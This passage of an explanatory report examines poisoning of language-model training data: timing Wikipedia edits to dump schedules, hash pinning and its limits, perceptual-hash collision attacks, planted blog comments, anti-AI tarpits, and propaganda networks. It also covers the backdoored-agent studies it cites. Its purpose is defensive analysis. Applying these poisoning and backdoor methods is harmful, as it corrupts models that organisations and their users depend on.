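The attack depends on knowing when the program will reach an article, and in 2022 outsiders could work this out. The program copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. It divided the articles among several parallel processes that each worked through its share in numerical order, and the job took nearly a day. The pace hardly changed from one dump to the next, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published live progress reports. Carlini and colleagues could use earlier dumps to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when the program would reach most articles.

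### How the 6.5% estimate works

An attacker can make the edit too late, after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's public edit records to calculate how often an attacker who best balanced these risks would succeed. They thought it would be unethical to test this by vandalising Wikipedia.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates the chance that a malicious Wikipedia edit would be included in a snapshot. It uses the comments editors left on edits from January 2021 to June 2022 to identify reversions and measure how long each took. The exact time when the program copied each article was unknown, but it could be narrowed down to an interval. The estimate cautiously counts an edit as successful only if it was made before the interval began and survived until the interval ended. The chance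 of success for an article is therefore zero if the edit came too late, and otherwise the probability that nobody would revert it before the end of the interval. Averaged over all articles, the chance was 6.5% with the best of the timings tried.

The estimate assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker could repeat the edit after a volunteer reverted it. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, and Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could usually get within an hour of the copying time, so the chance that a single well-timed edit is copied may be higher than 6.5%.

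In practice, though, nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses, so it would soon stop an attacker who tried to change every article. Carlini and colleagues also chose the best timing with hindsight, although they expect an attacker with more historical data could come close to it.

A large attack is even less plausible because it would need so many edits. At a success rate of 6.5% per attempt, an attacker would have to make about 3,800 bad edits within roughly a day to get 250 poisoned articles into a dump, the number Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. At the same rate, an attacker would have to try to replace the whole text of every article to poison about 0.1% of a corpus with as much Wikipedia in it as the Pile. Hu and colleagues used that share in their main experiments with agents. Frontrunning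 is therefore a more realistic way to plant a few false statements on chosen subjects than to plant a backdoor in the tax authority's agent, though an attacker could still combine it with other routes.

### Wikipedia in other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so an outsider can predict the copying times more accurately. In languages where people edit rarely, the team couldn't narrow down the copying times as well, so its cautious method gave very low estimates, which may partly reflect a lack of data.

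Rate limits and blocks apply in these languages too, so the real rates would again be lower. But developers of multilingual models tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text in these languages. The multilingual version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. A tax authority in a country whose national language has few speakers would have more reason to worry about this attack than one that works in English.

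### Shuffling the order or waiting a day

One of the two ways Carlini and colleagues proposed to make the timing harder to exploit was for Wikimedia to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would then have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure of getting it into the dump. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, much longer than the typical five minutes, because a minority of bad edits last a long time. That average is only about a tenth of the day, so the team calculated that random order would protect about 89.5% of articles, assuming the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the edit back.

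Wikimedia could also hold a snapshot for a day before publishing it and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Waiting five minutes would catch 50% of the vandalism, and waiting a day would catch 90%.

Both calculations use only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so the 90% figure excludes vandalism that nobody noticed. Carlini and colleagues also warn that an attacker could target quiet articles, or languages with few moderators, where bad edits last longer than average.

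### How Wikimedia makes its dumps now

The team told Wikimedia about the attack before publishing, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. The foundation has since rebuilt much of the dump process, but apparently for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2025), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, lists reliable service as the aim and doesn't mention poisoning.

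In January 2026 the foundation decided to publish files from the new system alongside the old dumps and to produce both only once a month (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). By August, its download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, listed the old text dumps as deprecated and directed users to the new ones. An attacker now has fewer dumps to target, but a poisoned dump remains the latest version for a month.

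Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025) describes the new system, in which scheduled jobs copy the text from tables in the foundation's internal data store instead of going through the live encyclopedia article by article. One of these tables holds the current version of every page, and Wikimedia updates it daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). An article's place in a day-long queue should therefore no longer determine when Wikimedia captures its text.

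This doesn't necessarily stop frontrunning. If a bad edit is live when Wikimedia updates the table, and no correction reaches it before the export, the edit can still end up in the published file. The tracker entries on the new system contain no mention of a random order or a waiting period for corrections. The 6.5% estimate applies to the 2022 process, and the risk under the new one could be higher or lower.

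The old system is also still in use, and Wikimedia has no plan to stop producing one of its files. That file contains the current text of articles, along with templates and some other pages, and several volunteers' programs depend on it. No one in the discussion of the changeover mentions any change in how the old system orders its work. Developers who train on the file may therefore still be exposed to much the same attack that Carlini and colleagues described.

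Wikimedia checks the data in the new system against the encyclopedia's own databases every day and every month. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes these comparisons, which look for versions that are missing or don't match. A vandalised version that Wikimedia has copied accurately would pass. The new files also come with SHA-256 cryptographic hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can use these to confirm that a file is the one Wikimedia exported, but not that its contents are harmless.

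### What a buyer can do without Wikimedia

The authority could apply a waiting period itself. The new system exports the full history of every page as well as the current text, so the authority could select a version of each article that had stood for at least a day without anyone reverting it. It would lose the most recent changes, which hardly matters for general training, and it would have to process far more text. In a test run, Wikimedia needed about 26 hours just to export the English history.

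Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial arm, also gives paying customers a computer-generated estimate of how likely editors are to revert each new version of an article. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use this score to decide whether to accept the latest edit or wait for the next one, and gives an example with an estimated 74% chance of reversion. The authority can set its own threshold, but the score only predicts what human editors will object to.

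Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could make gradual changes that look valid to human readers and affect only what a model learns. Editors would have no reason to revert them, so neither a waiting period nor accurately predicting reversions would keep them out. Most of the authority's text would come from ordinary websites anyway, where no volunteers review changes and waiting a day would help very little.

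## What a hash-pinned snapshot proves

Split-view poisoning works because users download something different from what the dataset's maintainer saw. A hash-pinned dataset prevents this, because each item, or the whole version, must match a hash the maintainer published.

### Checking a download

The maintainer downloads each item x, computes its hash h = H(x), and publishes h beside the item's web address. H is a fixed public function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Months later, a user downloads the file x′ that the address now serves and computes H(x′). The user keeps the file if the result equals h and discards it otherwise. Whoever bought the bakery's lapsed domain could still serve any picture, but the check would reject everything except the bakery's original photographs.

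An attacker can't find a different file that matches the pinned hash by trial and error. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different SHA-256 hash, so the attacker can't get gradually closer to the right value. Finding a match would take about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts.

Some published hashes are weaker. Carlini and colleagues report that the LAION datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes, but LAION describes using MD5 and SHA-1, which are older. Cryptographers can make two different files with the same MD5 hash, provided they create both files themselves. An attacker could therefore put up a harmless picture, wait for the maintainer to hash it, and then replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash. The buyer of the bakery's domain couldn't do this, because the bakery took the original photographs.

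The maintainer also has to compute the hashes before anyone tampers with the items. LAION assembled LAION-5B in the summer of 2022 and computed the hashes in early 2023. Unless it worked from copies it had saved earlier, the hash of any picture that somebody replaced in between matches the replacement. The gap is wider for LAION-400M. Its original image files are gone, so its hashes can only come from later downloads, made after many of the pictures had changed.

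### One hash, a long list or a tree

Separate hashes for five billion pictures take up 160 gigabytes. By comparison, one download of the LAION-5B picture dataset filled 240 terabytes, about 1,500 times as much, according to the page for the download tool *img2dataset* on PyPI, the public library of Python software. At 500 megabytes a second, one processor core could hash that download in less than six days.

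If the publisher distributes the data itself, as with FineWeb or a Wikipedia dump, a single 32-byte hash can cover an entire version. Checking it shows whether anything has changed, but not which item. For an index dataset, a hash can detect changes to the linked content only if it covers that content. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of each entry's web address and caption, which would still have matched after someone replaced the picture at that address.

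A hash tree lets someone check one item against a single hash for the whole dataset. The maintainer hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. A billion items need 30 rounds, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

Suppose an auditor has read a document and wants to confirm that it belongs to a billion-document corpus. The maintainer sends the 30 neighbouring hashes along the path from that document to the root, which total less than a kilobyte. The auditor hashes the document, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. After 30 steps, the result should equal the published root. Without the tree, the auditor would need the full 32-gigabyte list of hashes. For five billion documents, the maintainer would send 33 hashes.

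### How many pictures survive the check

According to PyPI, img2dataset by default computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of every file but doesn't compare it with anything. A user who skipped the check could therefore still compare the hashes later, if the maintainer has published SHA-256 hashes.

The check discards a lot of good pictures, which gives users a reason to leave it off. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC-3M, the Conceptual Captions dataset, from its original addresses and compared it with a copy they had from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the hash.

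A user who insisted on matching hashes would have kept a third of the original dataset and discarded 1.8 million pictures that still loaded. Most of those were probably harmless, but a user who kept them would have had no assurance that any particular one was. Carlini and colleagues needed to replace only 1,000 pictures for their attacks on a much larger dataset.

Maintainers who publish only a list can't easily distribute the pictures themselves, but a buyer can limit the loss by checking the download once, storing the files that pass and making new hashes for this private copy. Later training runs can then use the copy without losing more pictures. A text corpus that comes as complete files should pass the check unless the download goes wrong or somebody has tampered with it, so the tax authority would lose very little data by pinning if its agent only needed text.

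### Why a more tolerant hash doesn't stop an attacker

A perceptual hash would reject fewer good pictures, because it summarises how a picture looks instead of its exact bytes. One simple kind, aHash, can shrink a picture to a 16-by-16 grid of grey squares and record whether each square is brighter than average, which gives 256 bits. Resizing or re-encoding a photograph hardly changes these bits. COYO-700M includes a more complex kind, pHash, so that users can accept harmless changes.

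If a hash changes only slightly when the picture does, an attacker can approach the right value in small steps. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) took pairs of different pictures and adjusted the pixels of one, calculating each small change to bring its hash closer to the other's. With 256-bit hashes, they reached an exact match for 97.3% of pairs with pHash and for all of them with aHash. Accidental matches were rare, at 0.2% for aHash and less for pHash, so both would have looked reliable in a test on ordinary pictures.

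These attacks assume the attacker knows which hash function the defender uses. That is realistic for a public dataset, because its users need to know the function to run the check. An attacker could adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matched the one in the index.

Better-designed perceptual hashes are harder to attack, but they aren't safe either. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues studied PhotoDNA and PDQ, which large online services use to recognise known illegal images. The team couldn't calculate which pixel changes would bring a picture's hash closer to a target hash, so they made small random changes and used the effects on the hash to estimate which ones would. This let them alter a picture until its hash was close enough to an unrelated picture's hash to count as a match. They needed only the unrelated picture's hash, which an index dataset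 would publish for every entry. Online services reduce the risk by keeping their hash lists secret and having people review matches, which isn't practical for a public list of billions of pictures.

Perceptual hashes can also leak information about the pictures. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes how to approximate a picture from its hash alone, which is a drawback for maintainers who leave out the pictures partly for privacy.

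### What a match establishes

If a cryptographic hash matches, the user has exactly the bytes that the maintainer had when computing it. The maintainer may never have looked at those bytes, and somebody may have poisoned them years earlier. A picture's hash doesn't cover its caption unless the maintainer included the caption in the hashed data.

If a vandal's edit gets into a Wikipedia dump, for example, the published hash covers the vandalised text, and the edit stays in that version permanently. If a user corrected the edit in their own copy, that copy would no longer match the hash.

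Pinning does limit when an attacker can poison the data. Once the maintainer has published the hashes, nobody can slip new poison into that version, so someone who learns which corpus the tax authority has pinned is too late to change it. They would have to plant their text before the snapshot, probably without knowing who would train on it, though Hu and colleagues' simulated attacker succeeded without that knowledge.

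Pinning also lets users benefit from each other's checks. If a researcher finds a poisoned document in a pinned version, everyone who trained on that version knows their copy contains it and can remove it before training again.

### Who could still cheat

Carlini and colleagues' defence depends on an honest maintainer, an index nobody has tampered with and a download program that checks the hashes. If an attacker broke into the maintainer's website and replaced the published hashes, poisoned pictures would pass the check and the originals would fail it. A digital signature on the index would help, because the attacker would also need the maintainer's secret signing key.

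A signature wouldn't protect against a dishonest maintainer or an attacker who had stolen the key. Either could sign a separate index for the tax authority, with hashes that match poisoned files, and give everyone else the ordinary one. The authority's checks would all succeed, and it would have no reason to suspect that other users had received a different index.

Carlini and colleagues suggest making the contents of datasets public in logs that anyone can inspect, as certificate transparency does for website certificates. The maintainer could enter the root hash of every release in a public, append-only log, and the authority would refuse any release whose root wasn't there. To get a special version accepted, the maintainer would have to log it, and anyone watching the log could see two different roots for what should be the same release.

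The log's operator could also cheat by showing one log to the authority and another to everyone else. To make this detectable, the operator can store the log as a hash tree and sign its root, so that users can compare the roots they receive. A short proof, much like the one for a single document, then confirms that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. But somebody has to make these comparisons, and they won't reveal poisoned data if the maintainer gives every user the same copy.

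The download program needs checking too, since a tampered copy could report that every file matched. Many of these programs are open source, so outsiders can inspect the code. Carlini and colleagues suggest similar public records for the finished programs, which would let users confirm they are running the same copy as everyone else.

### When a frozen dataset needs correcting

Pinning preserves everything in a dataset, including material the maintainer later has to remove. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In its notice that day, LAION (2023) said, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European privacy law required that such data be deleted immediately.

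Copies of the old version remained in circulation and would still have passed a hash check. The news site 404 Media quoted Thiel as saying that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures". A user therefore has to check whether the maintainer has withdrawn a version, as well as whether the files match its hash.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada had supplied about 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links, and Thiel had supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with the hashes it had computed to prevent poisoning and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead, without anyone opening a link or looking at a picture. Resizing or re-encoding a known image would have changed its hash, so this method would have missed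 it. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that its software rated as very likely unsafe and whose captions looked suspicious.

The larger removal also made it safer to correct old copies. Users could compare the old and new lists and delete whatever was missing from the new one. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, that comparison would have given anyone with the old list a directory of suspected illegal images. Because LAION removed tens of millions of entries, most of them irrelevant, the illegal ones don't stand out.

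An authority that had trained an agent on the old version would now have to delete the illegal images. It could keep the old root hash, but it could no longer give an auditor the complete data that the hash was meant to verify.

Correcting a dataset also does not correct the models that developers have already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the cleaned release but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" too. One of these was an old version of Stable Diffusion that the Stanford researchers had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It remained easy to obtain for about eight months after Thiel's report, until the company Runway ML removed it.

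### What government agencies recommend

NSA and its partners released their guidance on 22 May 2025, according to *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Much of the guidance on web-scale data follows Carlini and colleagues. The agencies want curators to publish a hash for all the raw data in a dataset, and users to discard any download that doesn't match. They also want curators to recheck the web addresses periodically and remove changed items or flag them for review.

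Once an organisation has the data, the agencies want it to sign the dataset, record every lasting change as a new entry in an append-only log, and check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they say, the organisation should abort the training and audit the entire database. The log could help the authority find out who altered the data after it arrived, although the agencies accept that organisations may need to delete old material. It wouldn't show whether the maintainer had sent other users a different version. Detecting that would require a log shared between organisations.

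For raw web crawls, the agencies say there is no original curated version to attach hashes to. Anyone can hash the files in a crawl archive, but the hashes can only show that the files haven't changed since then, not that anyone has examined them. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would make an attack harder, but a similar rule for text would exclude any page that was the only source of its information.

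The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for the necessary checks not to use web-crawled datasets until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this advice would rule out FineWeb for a tax authority that couldn't examine it. The agencies also admit they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering out malicious data at this scale.

Some of the guidance is outdated. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but Souly and colleagues' results from later that year suggest that this doesn't work against backdoors.

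In March 2026, agencies from the same four countries, joined by Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, issued revised guidance on AI supply chains. The guidance covers models, software and hardware as well as data. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance again recommends hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists additions that include advice on quarantining and testing data before using it internally.

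Adding tests is sensible, but quarantine works best against files that do damage when opened. A poisoned document does nothing until a model trains on it. To test for poisoning directly, the authority would have to train a model on the quarantined data and then search that model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger, which is the same problem it had with the vendor's model.

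## Planted text that is already there when the crawler arrives

Hash checks don't help if a page already contained planted text when the crawler first copied it. The attacker doesn't need to own the page, because many respectable websites publish text from strangers, such as comments under an article, and a crawler copies that text too. Suppose someone comments on an accountancy blog that a certain file path now requires a particular command. The tax authority's records would correctly show that the text came from the blog, but not who wrote the comment.

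### From a comment box to the corpus

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus. A page first has to accept the comment. The comment then has to survive when software converts the page to plain text, and the page has to pass the curation pipeline, the series of filters that turns a crawl into a corpus. The team multiplied the chances of these steps:

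P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The team examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and the extraction software kept 71.9% of these. They then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, a large open corpus. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving about 5.5%. Removing duplicates made no difference.

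The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Most of those pages would have no comment box, so an attacker who looked for comment boxes first would need to post only 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. Software can do the posting. Graf and colleagues tried three automated methods on their own test copies of WordPress, by far the most common comment system they found, and all three worked without an account.

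Real websites would probably be harder to poison. The team didn't post on any, for ethical reasons, so no spam filter or moderator could remove the comments. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, only about 23% let visitors post without an account. The estimate also assumes that the crawler visits each page after the comment goes up. On the other hand, the language filter removed many pages because they weren't in English, and an attacker could avoid those pages.

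It's also unclear whether 250 comments would be enough. They would contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. An attacker would need to post almost 13 million comments to match the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiments with agents.

The filters did little to separate planted comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, and the team didn't consider the difference significant. The filters score each page as a whole, so a short comment hardly affects the result. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the minimum for quality. The team also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed. The revised comments didn't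 pass significantly more often, perhaps because the rest of the page matters more than the comment's wording.

### Routes and wordings that fail

An attacker could also try buying advertisements, which appear on other people's pages without the owners approving each one. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, but no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts.

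The team then revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does. About 76% of the slots now loaded an advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents the surrounding page can't read. A few slots contained readable text, but it was automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it from an advertiser.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. An invented trigger survived in 6.7%, but the harmful answers that accompanied it survived in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

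Rewriting should therefore help against triggers made of strange characters, but it offers less protection against false statements in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose about a normal-looking file path, a kind of poison that Graf and colleagues didn't test. A rewriting model might leave out the path or garble the command, but a faithful paraphrase would keep both.

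### Faulty text that crawlers have already collected

Some opponents of AI already serve planted text to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced several of their tools from discussions on Reddit to public training data. Nepenthes, a tarpit, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Poison Fountain is a service that generates normal-looking text and code with deliberate mistakes, which website owners can set up their sites to pass to crawlers.

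The team checked eight web addresses where Reddit users had said such tools were running. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored output from three of them, totalling 564 different documents: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers ran all three sites, so the figures are a poor guide to how many other website owners have succeeded. Common Crawl also stored 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine, but the team left these out of its total because no Reddit post had mentioned the sites.

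Before running the stored pages through curation filters, the team checked each one against the hash in Common Crawl's records and confirmed that it had the same planted text the crawler had received. Nobody can use hashes to recognise Poison Fountain's output elsewhere, though, because the service generates a new document for each request.

One Nepenthes page also reached FineWeb, the corpus that Hu and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues found it by searching 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls. The page included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. A single page of nonsense is unlikely to affect a model, but its presence shows that planted text can get into a released corpus.

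Faulty code passed even more easily. The team ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters for StarCoder2, an open family of models for programming, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Three team members examined 164 of the Poison Fountain documents by hand and found mistakes in 66.5% of them, and in 65.2% of those that passed the filters. The filters removed almost none of the mistakes because they check whether code is properly formed, not whether it works.

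StarCoder2's developers collected code from public repositories, so this kind of attack would work only if somebody uploaded the faulty code to one. A tool called Slopinator already automates such uploads. The risk matters to the tax authority because an agent that runs commands has to learn from code.

For ordinary text, the results depended heavily on the pipeline. The table shows the share of documents that passed the filters for three public corpora.

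| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters removed most of the Poison Fountain text, but they removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate. Most of the removed Poison Fountain text failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which does not test accuracy. The unfiltered pages did poorly partly because only 28.1% of them were in English.

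Small changes in layout can affect whether a page passes a filter more than its content does. The team rebuilt the homemade tarpit's page format and filled it with generated text. 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters when each paragraph ended with a full stop, but only 16.4% passed without that punctuation.

The team also tested examples from three published poisoning attacks known to affect models. These passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean versions. The team didn't train any models on the tools' output, so its effect on a finished model is unknown.

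### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues did train models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but they mixed the poison directly into the corpus instead of posting it online. They wrote short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. After training on this corpus, they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. They then tested the models on 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies, checking whether they gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice.

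The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred that answer than clean models of the same size. The percentages in the headings are the share of training tokens that were poisoned.

| Parameters | 0.1%, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after fine-tuning | 0.001%, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
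| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the higher dose, fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. These figures are for poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. The same questions and answers without speaker labels worked about as well before fine-tuning, but had no effect on the largest model afterwards.

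At the lower dose, the effect before fine-tuning grew with model size. One likely reason is that the team trained larger models on more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage of poisoned text put 20 times as much poison in the largest model's training data as in the smallest's. That fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage of the training data they make up.

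### Why larger models kept less of one poison and more of another

The results after fine-tuning seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose larger agents were much more likely to run the attacker's command. The two experiments differed in several ways, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

One planted behaviour was a preference for Boeing, and the other was a backdoor triggered by a file path. Clean chat examples teach a model how to answer ordinary questions, which could weaken the preference even if none of the examples mentions aircraft. They are much less likely to teach it anything about the file path. Larger models may learn more from the clean examples, which would weaken the preference but not the backdoor.

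How the teams wrote the poison may also matter. Hu and colleagues' effective documents stated a rule in many different settings. Graf and colleagues used 40 questions and answers for each pair of companies, so at the higher dose they must have repeated each one thousands of times. Their format was closer to the imitation chats that Hu and colleagues found much weaker. Even with those chats, the success rate for the ordinary-string trigger rose from zero in the smallest model to 3.2% in the largest.

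The measurements also differed. Graf and colleagues looked for a shift in probability between two answers, while Hu and colleagues mainly reported the 32-try success rate. That difference doesn't explain the trend, though, because Hu and colleagues' single-try rate also rose sharply with model size.

The amount of clean training doesn't explain it well either. Hu and colleagues used more stages of post-training than Graf and colleagues and went through their worked examples five times rather than twice, yet their backdoor survived. Graf and colleagues kept fine-tuning the same while pretraining grew with the model. Fine-tuning was therefore a smaller share of the larger models' training, but it removed more of the effect.

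The results may conflict less than they appear to, because the teams mostly tested models of different sizes. Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million parameters, and most of the decline in Graf and colleagues' results happened below 709 million. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the remaining effect rose slightly at every dose. These increases are small and could be noise, but they give the authority no reason to expect a larger model to be safer.

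General damage depends on model size in yet another way. Halder and colleagues found that both C and the exponent a in their formula Δ ≈ Cεᵃ increased with model size when they trained each model for a length suited to its size. A larger C means more damage, but because the poisoned share ε is less than 1, a larger exponent means less. A larger model could therefore be damaged more than a smaller one when the poisoned share is high and less when it is low. C and a also drifted as training continued, so whether larger models are more vulnerable can depend on the kind of harm and the stage of training.

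### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant text on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. Investigators later found that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more for AI training than for human readers.

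Chatbots can find these articles by searching the web while they answer, or developers can include them in training data. Only inclusion in training data would affect the weights of a model that the tax authority trained itself, but most of the evidence is about web search. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that report for using obscure questions and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they had identified it as disinformation.

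Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that 5% of 416 answers supported false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were mostly filling gaps where reliable sources had published little.

Newer studies also suggest that results depend heavily on which questions are asked. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, reports that on topics with little mainstream coverage, two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examines 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states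 owned or influenced, but across all languages the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to such sources. The researchers mainly blamed the way the assistants choose sources. A developer can block a website from live searches, but that doesn't remove anything a model has already learned.

There is less evidence about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The group couldn't test whether a model had learned from most of them. The model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had training data only up to December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

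DFRLab also gave the model the opening of a false 2023 story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, published by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a different Russian propaganda operation, even though Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. A page's presence in a crawl is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from it, and a model's failure to reproduce a page doesn't prove that the page had no influence.

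Pravda pages are difficult to count in a filtered corpus. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi matched 306 suspected domains against Nvidia's Nemotron corpus and found about 22,000 documents in its high-quality part. But in an earlier search of Common Crawl, Brandizzi judged only about 2.68% of the matched documents to be outright propaganda. About two-thirds of those matches were Ukrainian and Slovak pages, and both countries have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the list may have included legitimate news sites.

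The evidence is stronger for Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, matched 3.1 million documents in the CulturaX corpus, 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, to state-coordinated media. Among the Chinese-language documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The team then continued training an open model, Llama-2-13b, on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The experiment shows this kind of text can change a model, but the team added it at the end of training, where it may have had more influence than the same text scattered through a large corpus.

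The developers of TildeOpen excluded the Pravda network's domains from their training data. The tax authority could do the same, but the material also reaches other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network in Wikipedia's source lists and in notes that users of X attach to posts. In *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites.

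## Curated subsets and poison filters

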